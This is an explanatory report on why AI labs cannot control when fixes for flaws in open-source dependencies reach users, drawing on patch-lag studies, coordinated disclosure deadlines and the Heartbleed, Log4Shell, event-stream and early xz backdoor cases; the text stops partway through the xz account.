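# Open-source flaws that AI labs can find but cannot fix on their own schedule

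## Why a lab can read open-source code but not repair it alone

Open-source software is published with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute that code. AI labs use a great deal of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $1.5 million to a non-profit that looks after hundreds of open-source projects. Anthropic's security chief, Vitaly Gudanets, described AI at the time as "built on decades of open source infrastructure" (Apache Software Foundation, 2026).

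Volunteers, foundations and other companies maintain most open-source code. A lab that finds a security flaw in it can read the faulty lines and often fix its own copy within days. Getting the fix into the official version takes longer because the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it and when to release it. Other projects that contain the same code then have to adopt the fix, each on its own schedule.

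### Who may change what

A *dependency* is software written by others that a program needs to run or be built. Mistral, a French AI lab, serves models through vLLM, an open-source inference server (a program that loads a trained model and answers users' requests with it). In one configuration, vLLM moves data between machines with a package called NIXL, which relies on a communication library called UCX. *Heaps do lie* (Felardos, 2026) describes this chain from inside Mistral. The lab chose vLLM directly but got UCX as a *transitive dependency*, meaning a dependency of another dependency.

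*Upstream* is the project where people develop and officially release a piece of software, and those who use it are *downstream*. One or more upstream *maintainers* have the authority to accept changes and publish *releases*, the numbered versions that everybody else installs. Anyone may propose a change to vLLM, but only its maintainers can *merge* it into the official code. Maintainers sometimes also write a *backport*, a fix adapted to an older version that people still run.

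A user who wants code that differs from the project's can keep a *fork*, a separately maintained copy. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built its inference engine on an early fork of vLLM and later said the divergence between the two codebases was an obstacle to publishing the engine. Mistral's newer models run on upstream vLLM without a fork, according to Red Hat (2025), a software company whose engineers help maintain vLLM.

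A *CVE* is a public catalogue number for one known security flaw, such as CVE-2023-4863 for a flaw in the image library libwebp. The catalogue is incomplete. Anthropic, which uses its models to look for flaws in open-source projects, has seen maintainers ship a fix without publishing any advisory, so a lab that only watches for new CVE numbers will miss some repairs.

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of secrecy is called the *embargo*. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives maintainers 90 days. If users can get a fix within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix is released. Otherwise it publishes at the 90-day deadline. A flaw that attackers can use before a fix is available is a *zero-day*, and attackers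 may have found it on their own long before any deadline.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. Earlier reports keep a 90-day deadline. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. These deadlines determine how long Anthropic keeps the details secret, but they don't oblige maintainers to have a fix ready.

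### What an AI lab runs

No frontier lab publishes a full inventory of its software. Outsiders have to infer what a lab uses from engineering posts, talks and the technical summaries released with new models, and some of that material is old. When Anthropic explained three faults in its serving systems in September 2025, it wrote, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

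Labs generally build on an operating system, usually Linux, and system libraries that handle tasks such as memory, compression and encryption. Felardos mentions that Mistral's engineers switched to a newer edition of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, while chasing a bug. On top of this layer, labs use Python packages and a training framework, the library in which researchers define a neural network and run the arithmetic of training. DeepSeek's training system relies on the framework PyTorch. For a robotics model of July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) names JAX, an open-source framework that Google develops, and ML Pathways.

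A job scheduler spreads work over many machines. In 2018, OpenAI was running experiments on Kubernetes, an open-source system that does this, in clusters of more than 2,500 machines, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Lockwood notes that OpenAI also used Ray, a framework for scaling up training, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But this layer is only partly open source. In an older Datadog talk, *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI*, an OpenAI engineer puts two in-house frameworks, Rapid and Rcall, at the same level as Ray.

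Nishihara (2025) writes in *An Open Source Stack for AI Compute* that many teams are settling on a combination of Kubernetes, Ray, PyTorch and vLLM. His company develops Ray, so he has an interest in saying so, but the labs' public statements fit his claim reasonably well.

Labs also depend on developer tools, many of them written in JavaScript, and have started to buy their suppliers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reaches millions of users as an executable built with Bun, an open-source program for running JavaScript. When Anthropic acquired Bun in late 2025, Bun's team said, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, which makes the widely used Python tools uv, Ruff and ty. Such a purchase gives the lab control of one upstream project, but not necessarily of that project's own dependencies. Bun, for example, runs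 JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, the engine of Apple's Safari browser.

A lab may not have a complete inventory for its own use either. Python packages usually arrive as "wheels", archives that the installer unzips. Nothing is compiled during installation, so any library written in C has to be compiled beforehand and included in the wheel, and the package's metadata doesn't have to mention it. For *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) installed Pillow, a popular image package that contains copies of libwebp, the compression library xz and several other libraries, and ran two common security scanners on the installation. Both listed the Python packages but none of the libraries inside. When attackers were exploiting CVE-2023-4863, a libwebp flaw reachable through Pillow, Pillow users had no easy way of knowing that libwebp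 was there.

Larson found that 212 of the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages bundle system libraries in this way. That is a lower bound, because he counted only libraries that one tool had put in a folder with a recognizable name. Scanners can't identify the bundled libraries unless the package includes a list of its parts, which a new standard, PEP 770, allows. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects ship such lists.

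### How long a fix takes

*Patch lag* is the time from the report of a flaw to a corrected version running on a given user's machines. It is the sum of several waits:

- from report to acknowledgement, when a maintainer answers;
- from acknowledgement to fix, when the maintainers merge a correction;
- from fix to release, when they publish a version that contains it;
- from release to adoption, when the packages in between take up that version;
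- from adoption to deployment, when the user installs the result.

If each of several packages bundles the one below it, a fix has to wait for adoption at every level, because no package can pass on a fix it has not yet received.

Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the wait for adoption the "upstream patch gap" and argues that it considerably lengthens the life of a flaw. He points out that a flaw is fixed for the end user only once the update is on the device. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details, to give downstream projects early notice. The team was still updating its list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, in November 2026.

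By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, about 71%, and patched 629, about 12%. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), published in June, gave the total reported as 1,596. Most of the reports were therefore only months old by November, so the 12% is not a final success rate.

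The meaning of "patched" in this count is also slightly unclear. Anthropic's main page refers to fixes that maintainers have created and released, but the glossary in its *About this dashboard* requires only that a patch has "landed", which can happen weeks before release. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recounts that in February 2026 Joe Malcolm, a contributor to a public security mailing list, looked up three flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples and found that the fixes for two of them were not in any release at the time. Anthropic itself notes that even a released patch may not be widely installed.

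Of these waits, the lab controls only deployment, and only on its own machines. It has some influence over the earlier ones. Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its report when its tools produce one, and it aims to contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days. But someone upstream still has to read the patch, test it and take responsibility for it afterwards. Now that its models have made flaws much easier to find, Anthropic identifies the bottleneck as the human capacity to triage and report them and to design and deploy patches.

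### An invented example

Suppose A is a small C library that unpacks compressed images, and B is a Python package for loading images that includes a copy of A in its wheel. A lab runs B on the servers where its users upload images. On Monday 2 March 2026, one of the lab's engineers finds that a malformed image can make A write outside its allotted memory, which might let an attacker take over the server.

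| Date (2026) | Event | Wait | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The lab reports the flaw to A's maintainer | | The lab |
| 12 March | The maintainer replies | 10 days | A's maintainer |
| 6 April | The maintainer merges a fix | 25 days | A's maintainer, with the lab's help |
| 20 April | A new release of A contains the fix | 14 days | A's maintainer |
| 18 May | B publishes a version that bundles the new A | 28 days | B's maintainers |
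| 25 May | The lab installs the new B | 7 days | The lab |

The lab controls seven of the 84 days of patch lag, but it does not have to remain exposed throughout. On the first day it can refuse the affected image format or move image loading to an isolated machine. It can also make a *private patch* by correcting its own copy of A and rebuilding B with it. If that takes until 4 March, the upload servers are protected from the flaw more than eleven weeks before the official version of B reaches them.

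Everyone else who runs B has to wait until 18 May for the new release. Under Project Zero's rule, the details of the flaw would become public on 20 May, 30 days after A's release and two days after B's. A user who needs a week to install the new B, as the lab does, would spend five days exposed to attackers who can read those details. If A's maintainer had never answered, the details would have become public on 31 May with no official fix.

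In June, an engineer at the lab discovers that a data-labelling tool from an outside supplier contains its own old copy of A. No scanner had listed this copy, and the private patch to B did not fix it. Because the supplier does not share its source code, the lab can only switch the tool off or wait for the supplier to fix it.

Mistral had a similar problem with the chain from vLLM to UCX, although it involved a reliability bug, not a security flaw. Memory use on a server climbed by 400 megabytes a minute, which kept the lab from deploying the configuration for days. Felardos and colleagues traced the leak to a copy of UCX inside the NIXL package. They stopped it on their own machines with a single setting and merged a fix into vLLM to spare other users. Changing the faulty default was up to the UCX and NIXL developers, who scheduled it for a future NIXL release.

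### The sense in which a flaw is unfixable

The lab can usually write a patch for these flaws, and in the example it had one running in two days. But it cannot set the date of the official fix or repair every bundled copy of the flawed code. In this report, a flaw is "unfixable" for a lab when other people control both.

If the lab published its own patch before B's maintainers released a fix, it would show attackers where the faulty lines are. They could study the patch the same day, whereas most users of B don't build their own software and would have to wait for the maintainers anyway. Early publication makes sense when attackers already know about the flaw, which is roughly the case for which Anthropic reserves its seven-day target. Otherwise, it would protect a few skilled users and put the rest at greater risk.

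Owning the upstream project solves only part of the problem. Anthropic owns Bun, so it can decide when to release a corrected version, but it cannot replace the old copy in every program that other developers have already built with Bun.

### Accident and sabotage

So far the flaw has been an accident that the maintainer wants fixed as much as the lab does. Coordinated disclosure depends on this. It fails if a trusted person planted the code, because a private report may go straight to the attacker, who can use the embargo to hide the evidence or strike early. In a *maintainer takeover*, someone gains a project's trust and authority in order to insert malicious code, as happened with xz, the compression library that Pillow also includes.

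An attacker also doesn't have to gain a project's trust. In a *hijacked release*, the attacker publishes a malicious version under a real project's name, using stolen credentials or a subverted release process. The Atlantic Council cites two waves of self-replicating malicious packages, Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026, and stresses that they targeted maintainers' accounts and publishing systems rather than mistakes in the code. The honest maintainers are victims too, and they can help once they have their accounts back.

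A lab should handle updates differently depending on whether a flaw was accidental or came from a hijacking. Each day of delay in patching an accidental flaw adds risk, because the old version is dangerous. After a hijacking, the newest version is the dangerous one, so the users who update fastest are harmed first, and the fix may be to return to an earlier release. Reading the source code also helps less after a hijacking, because the published package may contain something that the public code does not, and a competent saboteur will try to make a planted flaw look like an ordinary mistake.

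## From Heartbleed to Log4Shell: how slowly fixes reached users, 2014 to today

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidental flaws in widely used open-source code, and the maintainers wanted to fix them. OpenSSL's maintainers released a fix six days after they received the first report, and Log4j's took 16 days. Most of the delay came afterwards, while users worked out whether they had the faulty code and waited for someone to fix their copy.

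### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections between computers. In 2014 Apache and Nginx, the web servers behind about two thirds of popular sites, relied on it, as did many mail servers, firewalls and office printers. A handful of developers maintained it, most in their spare time.

The flaw was in a minor feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message containing some data and a number giving the data's length, and the other sends the data back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the data's actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes and claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and the server would reply with those few bytes followed by whatever was next to them in its memory. That could include passwords or the server's private key, which it uses to prove its identity to visitors.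 The fix makes OpenSSL discard any message whose stated length is greater than its actual length.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, traces who knew of the flaw and when. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, learned of it privately and patched on 31 March, a day before Google told OpenSSL. The security firm Codenomicon also found the flaw on 2 April and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which informed OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL published the fix that day because two groups had now found the flaw independently.

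Google ran a private Heartbleed patch for 17 days before the public could install an official one. Red Hat and Debian, which package OpenSSL for Linux users, had less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. An AI lab that finds a flaw itself can also patch its own systems early, but if somebody else finds it, the lab may get no notice before the flaw becomes public.

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the internet two days after the disclosure, so they had to estimate how many sites had been vulnerable at the start. For the upper bound, they found that 60% of popular HTTPS sites (those offering encrypted connections) still supported Heartbeat, and that 91% of these ran server software known to be affected, which gives about 55%. For the lower bound, they looked for sites that supported two newer encryption standards, because OpenSSL had introduced these in the same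 version as Heartbeat. About 33% of sites supported them before the disclosure, and 73% of those ran affected software, which gives 24%.

Within a day, all but five of the 100 most visited sites had patched, and within two days the whole top 500 had. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June. Nearly all of that drop came in about the first two weeks. Both figures are slightly too low, because the scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines.

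Ten networks, most of them belonging to web-hosting firms, contained more than half of the vulnerable machines that Durumeric and colleagues found on 9 April. When several of these firms patched in late April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% within a day. The researchers also identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, including printers, network drives, security cameras and a till system for pizzerias. The owner of such a device usually can't replace its copy of OpenSSL and has to wait for the manufacturer to update it.

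The number of vulnerable systems found in scans by the security firm Errata Security also levelled off. Errata counted 600,000 when the flaw became public, according to TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers*. HotHardware's *Over 300,000 Web Servers Still Vulnerable to the Heartbleed Bug* reported that the count was 318,239 a month later and 309,197 a month after that, a drop of less than 3% in the second month. Two days after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues had estimated a much higher total of about two million, and Errata thought firewalls and a congested network had hidden some servers from its scans. The trend, which is the same in both series, is therefore more useful than the totals.

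Installing the new OpenSSL was only part of the repair. Attackers might already have copied a server's private key, so the operator needed a new key and a new certificate, which confirms that the key belongs to the site. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of the sites that replaced certificates kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A year later Venafi, a security company that sells certificate management, scanned more than 600,000 machines belonging to large corporations and found that 15% had completed every step, according to Fortune (2015). The other 85% may well have been patched.

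Some operators hadn't realized they were affected. Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues started writing to the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines. They wrote in two waves so they could compare operators they had already contacted with those they had not. The contacted operators patched 47% more often.

Embarrassment over OpenSSL's thin staffing led to new funding. In April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large technology companies paid for work on OpenSSL and other neglected software. Anthropic's gift to the Apache Software Foundation in 2026 has much the same purpose. Such funding can help a project find and fix flaws sooner, but a fix was already available for the servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed in June 2014.

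### How long a flaw goes unnoticed

Researchers have since measured the separate delays that Heartbleed exposed. Before patch lag begins, a flaw stays in the code until somebody finds it, and meanwhile the faulty version spreads into more products.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 large projects written mainly in C and C++, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. To estimate when each flaw was introduced, the researchers used version history to date the lines its fix touched, then took a weighted average of those dates. They tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins had been traced by hand. Its estimates were off by 117 days on average, but individual estimates were often wrong by years, so the results are reliable only for large groups of flaws.

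Flaws survived for a median of 1,078 days and a mean of 1,501, or about four years. The mean was 758 days in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 2,602 in OpenSSL. It was 2,872 in PHP, the web programming language at the centre of the PHP2Shell emergency of October 2026.

Apart from the very oldest flaws, the lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that survive longer than *t* days is

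*S(t) = e^(−t/1501)*

Heartbleed was 828 days old when OpenSSL fixed it. By this formula 58% of flaws last longer, so it was fairly young. The Log4Shell code had been in place for 3,062 days, which only about 13% of flaws exceed. (Log4j is written in Java, which the study didn't cover, so that comparison is loose.)

An exponential distribution also implies a constant rate of discovery. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for six years has the same chance, roughly 22%, of being found in the next twelve months as one introduced yesterday. This holds only for flaws that somebody eventually finds, since the others never enter the data. Still, it is a reason not to assume that old, heavily used code is free of flaws.

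Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws at repair was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought projects were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. If projects had instead been clearing a backlog and adding few new flaws, the shape of the age distribution should have changed, and it did not. The researchers also looked for an effect of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Open-source projects widely adopted fuzzing around 2016, but the lifetimes of Linux flaws showed no visible change by 2020. The data end before AI models began to search for flaws on a large scale.

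### From fix to release

A merged fix is already public, but most users have to wait for the release that includes it. Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams measured this delay in *Open or Sneaky?* (2021). They gathered 4,377 security advisories (public notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects) from seven package collections, and could date both the fix and the release for 2,001 of them.

The median gap was four days, but a quarter of the releases took 20 days or more. On npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, half the releases came within 24 hours. Maven, its counterpart for Java, was the slowest, with a median of 13 days.

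These figures make the projects look better than they should, because the researchers had to leave out 1,233 advisories for which their database listed no corrected version. The median therefore measures how fast projects publish a fix once they have one, and does not measure how often they produce one.

Advisories also tended to come out before or after the fixed release, not alongside it. For 22% of the advisories, the flaw was public before a fixed release existed, and for 10% it was public before there was even a fix. Users in this second group waited a median of 32 days from the advisory to the release. Where the release came first, the advisory followed a median of 25 days later. Until then, a company that relied on a scanner to warn it about known flaws would have received no warning. Release notes were not a reliable substitute, since almost 40% of the security releases had no note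 that documented the fix.

Attackers who watch the code itself can learn of a flaw before the fix is released. Imtiaz and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the release came at least 20 days after the fix. In 27 of them the advisory appeared only after the release, as it should, but in 14 of those 27 the developers had openly mentioned the security problem when making or discussing the change.

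### From release to adoption

The longest delays start after maintainers finish a fix. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) followed fixes through npm in *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes*, and later extended the study with data up to August 2020.

They first examined 231 releases by hand to see what else users have to accept to get a fix. The median fix changed ten lines, but the release that carried it changed 219. Developers who update have to check that none of the other changes breaks their own program. Bundling a fix with other changes sometimes delays its release as well. The maintainers of socket.io, a package for network communication, merged a fix in April 2012 and released it 89 days later.

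The researchers then traced fixes for 617 flaws through 416,582 downstream packages. A package that used the corrected one directly was one hop away, a package that used that package was two hops away, and so on. They also separated fixes in a project's newest line of versions from fixes in older lines that it still supported, which often require a backport.

| Distance from the corrected package | Median wait, newest line | Median wait, older supported line |
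|---|---|---|
| One hop | 164 days | 89 days |
| Two hops | 157 days | 139 days |
| Three hops | 130 days | 101 days |
| Four hops or more | 112 days | 96 days |

Each row gives only the delay at that step. Adding the medians gives a crude estimate of about 450 days in total for a package three hops from a fix in the newest line.

Chinthanet and colleagues had expected fixes in the newest line to spread faster, but fixes in older lines did, though the difference was small among flaws of equal severity. A plausible reason is that a fix for an older line lets users stay on a version they know works. A fix that comes only in a new major version, which may be incompatible with the old one, can discourage them from updating at all. In 54% of such cases, the direct users in the sample removed the package instead of updating it.

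Developers apparently did put urgent fixes first, but were still slow to adopt them. Direct users took a median of 91 days to adopt fixes for high-severity flaws and 194 days for medium-severity ones.

### How Log4Shell worked

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep a log, a record of events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. Logs often contain text from outside the program, such as a wrong user name that someone typed into a login form.

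Log4j offered a convenience called a lookup. When a piece of text contained an expression in a special notation, Log4j replaced the expression with a value that it looked up somewhere else. In July 2013 a member of the public asked the project to support lookups through JNDI, a standard part of Java that can fetch objects from other computers, and supplied the code. The maintainers reviewed and accepted it. Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report of a panel that the US government had set up to study major security incidents, describes what followed from this combination. An attack runs like this:

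1. The attacker enters a lookup expression where the program expects ordinary text, such as a user name. The expression contains the address of a computer that the attacker controls.
2. The program writes the text to its log.
3. Log4j treats the expression as an instruction and contacts the attacker's computer.
4. That computer supplies Java code, and the program runs it.

The attacker needs no password, and nobody at the victim's end has to click anything. The US government's vulnerability database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Each part worked roughly as its designers intended, but the combination was dangerous because it let strangers' text trigger a feature meant for the program's own developers.

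Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw, though a thorough audit might have caught it. The Board concluded that a reviewer who understood the security risks of JNDI could have spotted the problem in 2013, but the volunteers had no such reviewer to call on.

### The leak and the four releases

An engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. The foundation decided that an embargo would be impractical because so many organizations used Log4j. Its developers began discussing the fix publicly on 29 November, merged it on 5 December, and tagged a trial version the next day, without issuing a warning.

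On 9 December the engineer wrote again. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack, and reports of real attacks were appearing on Twitter. The foundation brought forward the official release of version 2.15.0, publishing it on 10 December. The Board thought it reasonable to suspect that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this. A technology company had seen one earlier burst of activity, on 1 and 2 December, which looked like tests of the engineer's demonstration. The Board found no other sign of attacks before the leak.

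Log4j's maintainers released their fix five days after making it, faster than the 13-day median that Imtiaz and colleagues had found for Maven packages. But word of the flaw got out during those five days, and five days after the release the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

The case also exposed a weakness in coordinated disclosure. Chinese rules require companies to tell a government ministry about flaws in their own products within two days of discovery. Alibaba informed the ministry on 13 December, after the flaw became public, and news media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company. The Board couldn't establish the reason for the reported penalty. It worried that the rules could give the Chinese government time to exploit a flaw before a fix exists, and that punishing Alibaba would discourage others from reporting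 flaws to maintainers first.

Version 2.15.0 turned out to be the first of four corrections in less than three weeks.

| Log4j version | Date of the CVE (2021) | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Log4Shell itself (CVE-2021-44228) |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | A remaining way to run an attacker's code (CVE-2021-45046) |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | A way to make a program stop responding (CVE-2021-45105) |
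| 2.17.1 | 28 December | A way to run code for an attacker who can already change the logging settings (CVE-2021-44832) |

The first fix limited which computers JNDI could contact and stopped Log4j from interpreting lookups in logged messages by default. But attackers could still reach JNDI if a program used certain settings. Version 2.16.0 turned JNDI off by default. By then many researchers were reading the same code, and they found more flaws.

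A company that had worked through the weekend to install 2.15.0 had to install another update the following week, and two more after that if it wanted every fix. The Board writes of "patching fatigue". The later flaws were also less dangerous than the first, so with each release users had to decide whether another round of disruption was worth it.

This history complicates any count of "vulnerable" copies. A program with version 2.16.0 is safe from Log4Shell, but a scanner will rightly flag it for the later flaws. Log4j 1, the older generation of the library, never had the lookup feature added in 2013, but it has a separate flaw, CVE-2021-4104, which is remedied by moving to Log4j 2. An old copy of Log4j is therefore a reason to check a program, but doesn't prove that Log4Shell works against it.

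### Finding every copy

Thousands of other software packages contained Log4j, and many organizations had it only because a product they had bought included it. The Apache Software Foundation has no customer list, since anybody can download the library without telling it. Common scanning methods often failed to find copies inside other components. Larson had the same problem in tests on Python packages.

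A software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, should in theory have solved this. The Board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used such lists, and none reported using one to find a vulnerable copy of Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers. An accurate inventory of the organization's own systems and a practised emergency routine did help, but few organizations had both.

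Administrators who could not upgrade Log4j at once could delete the single file that contained the dangerous code. Others blocked their servers from opening outside connections, which prevents Log4j from fetching the attacker's code. Some filtered incoming requests or unplugged the affected machines. These measures gave them more time, which was valuable to customers whose supplier had no update ready. But each measure had to be applied to a copy that somebody had already found, and most left the flaw in place.

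One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than 16 years of one person's working time. Some of this work took time away from other urgent tasks, including fixing other flaws.

When the Board reported in July 2022, seven months after the disclosure, many organizations had still not patched all their copies. The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". It based this judgement on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organizations and individuals. It had no census of vulnerable systems and gave no percentage.

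It also reported, with some surprise, that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. Both findings rest on incomplete data, because no central body collected reports of break-ins and many organizations didn't record whether Log4Shell had played a part. Researchers also did so much harmless scanning that real attacks were even harder to identify.

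### Packages since Log4Shell

Recent studies of package collections suggest that the conditions that made Log4Shell so hard to clean up are still normal. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) sampled around four million releases from Maven Central, where Java developers get most of their libraries. About 1% had a known flaw in their own code, while about 46.8% inherited one through a transitive dependency, a package required by another package. A team that checks only the packages it chose itself would therefore miss most of its known flaws. Not all of these flaws are dangerous, since a program may never use the faulty part of a library.

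The JavaScript world looks somewhat better, though the two studies count differently. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) traced everything that a random sample of 1,077,946 npm packages depends on, and found a known flaw somewhere in the chain for 21.6% of them. On average, four years and eleven months passed between the first vulnerable version and the fix. Just 23 flaws accounted for half of the cases, so in principle a few well-chosen repairs could clear up much of the problem, as long as the packages in between adopt the corrected versions.

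Projects that depend on a vulnerable library often take months to adopt a fix. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) gives a median response time of 151 days for Java packages that used the library directly and had a fix available, based on 46,536 cases. Using data from before Log4Shell, Chinthanet and colleagues had found 164 days for direct users on npm when the fix was in the library's newest release line. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign of a dramatic improvement.

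Most studies look at either maintainers or their users, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a delay. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 CVEs in Maven packages from maintainers to users. For the 593 with complete dates, they compared the date the fix was released with the date the flaw appeared in the US vulnerability database.

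In 82% of cases the fixed release came out before the flaw was published, so users had a chance to update before it was widely known. In the other 18%, no fixed release was available on the day of publication. For high-severity flaws in that group, the release came a median of about eight weeks later, and for one small set of critical flaws it came twenty weeks later. Even a lab that installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed for that long, unless it had a private patch or a workaround.

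When a fix was available before the flaw became public, users seldom adopted it early. Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 cases in which a downstream project adopted a fix, and 85% of these came after the flaw was public. This is partly because maintainers had made 43% of the fixes without publicly mentioning security, which hides the flaw from attackers for a while but gives users no way to tell that the new version is urgent.

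Even public warnings seem to have had little direct effect. The researchers read a sample of the discussions that accompanied the updates, and only 7% mentioned the flaw. Most projects had removed it by accident during routine maintenance. In the two most common sequences of events, a median of 105 and 58 days passed after publication before anyone proposed the update. The project then adopted it within a week, so reviewing and testing the new version evidently caused little of the delay.

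Dependabot, a tool from the code-hosting site GitHub, can watch a project's dependencies and suggest every new version as it appears. Projects with these automatic version updates switched on adopted fixes a median of 10.4 days after release, against 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Some of the difference is probably because well-run projects are more likely to set up such a tool and would update faster anyway. The figures also leave out every project that never updated. But the gap is large, and many more projects could try the feature. Although 78% of the downstream projects had used Dependabot in some form, only 8.5% of the adoptions happened with automatic version updates switched on.

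## The xz utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024: an attack on a maintainer's trust

Automatic updates deliver malicious releases as quickly as fixes. JavaScript developers learned this in 2018 from event-stream, an npm package for processing data as it arrives. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages and had not used this one for years, but other people were downloading it about two million times a week.

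### The stranger who took over event-stream

In August or early September 2018, someone with the user name right9ctrl offered to help. In a comment reprinted in *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018), Tarr later explained that "he emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module". Tarr gave the stranger full rights to publish new versions.

The new maintainer, right9ctrl, began with harmless improvements, as Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. On 9 September right9ctrl added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which supplied a function that another user had requested in 2015. Event-stream's settings accepted any compatible later version of flatmap-stream, so when a version containing malicious code came out on 5 October, projects that automatically took compatible updates received it through event-stream. Right9ctrl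 also removed the dependency from event-stream's next major version, so anyone who read only the newest code would have found nothing wrong.

The attacker had encrypted the malicious code using the description of the Bitcoin wallet Copay as the key, so it worked only inside Copay. There it stole the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the encrypted part was in a file disguised as test data, and Copay's developers confirmed that they had shipped it to users in several versions.

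The attack was discovered partly by luck. On 29 October a developer reported that an unrelated tool was printing a warning about an outdated function. The warning appeared because the malicious code was calling that function. Another user worked out the cause and raised the alarm on 20 November, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. Arvanitis and colleagues thought that conventional program analysis would probably have missed the attack and that applications have too many dependencies for people to check by hand.

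Many developers blamed Tarr. He replied in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that sharing publishing rights had been common since npm's early days, and that the stranger had seemed to want to help. "If it's not fun anymore, you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package," he wrote. He suggested that users either pay maintainers or help with the work.

### Lasse Collin and his helper

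The attack on xz used a similar opening, but the attacker spent more than two years on it. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, helped design the .xz compression format between 2005 and 2008. He went on to maintain xz utils, a set of tools built around a library called liblzma, working unpaid and almost alone. The format is widely used by Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which combine the operating system with thousands of ready-made packages.

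In 2021 an account named JiaT75 made its first known contribution to an open-source project, libarchive, which is another library for compressed files. The change replaced a safe function for printing text with a less secure one. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the change suspicious in retrospect and says nobody spotted it at the time.

The same person, under the name Jia Tan, then approached xz. The fullest chronology is *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox. Jia Tan's early patches still look harmless. The first, sent to the project's public mailing list on 29 October 2021, was a settings file for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which are a defence against tampering. Collin merged the first code under Jia Tan's authorship on 7 February 2022.

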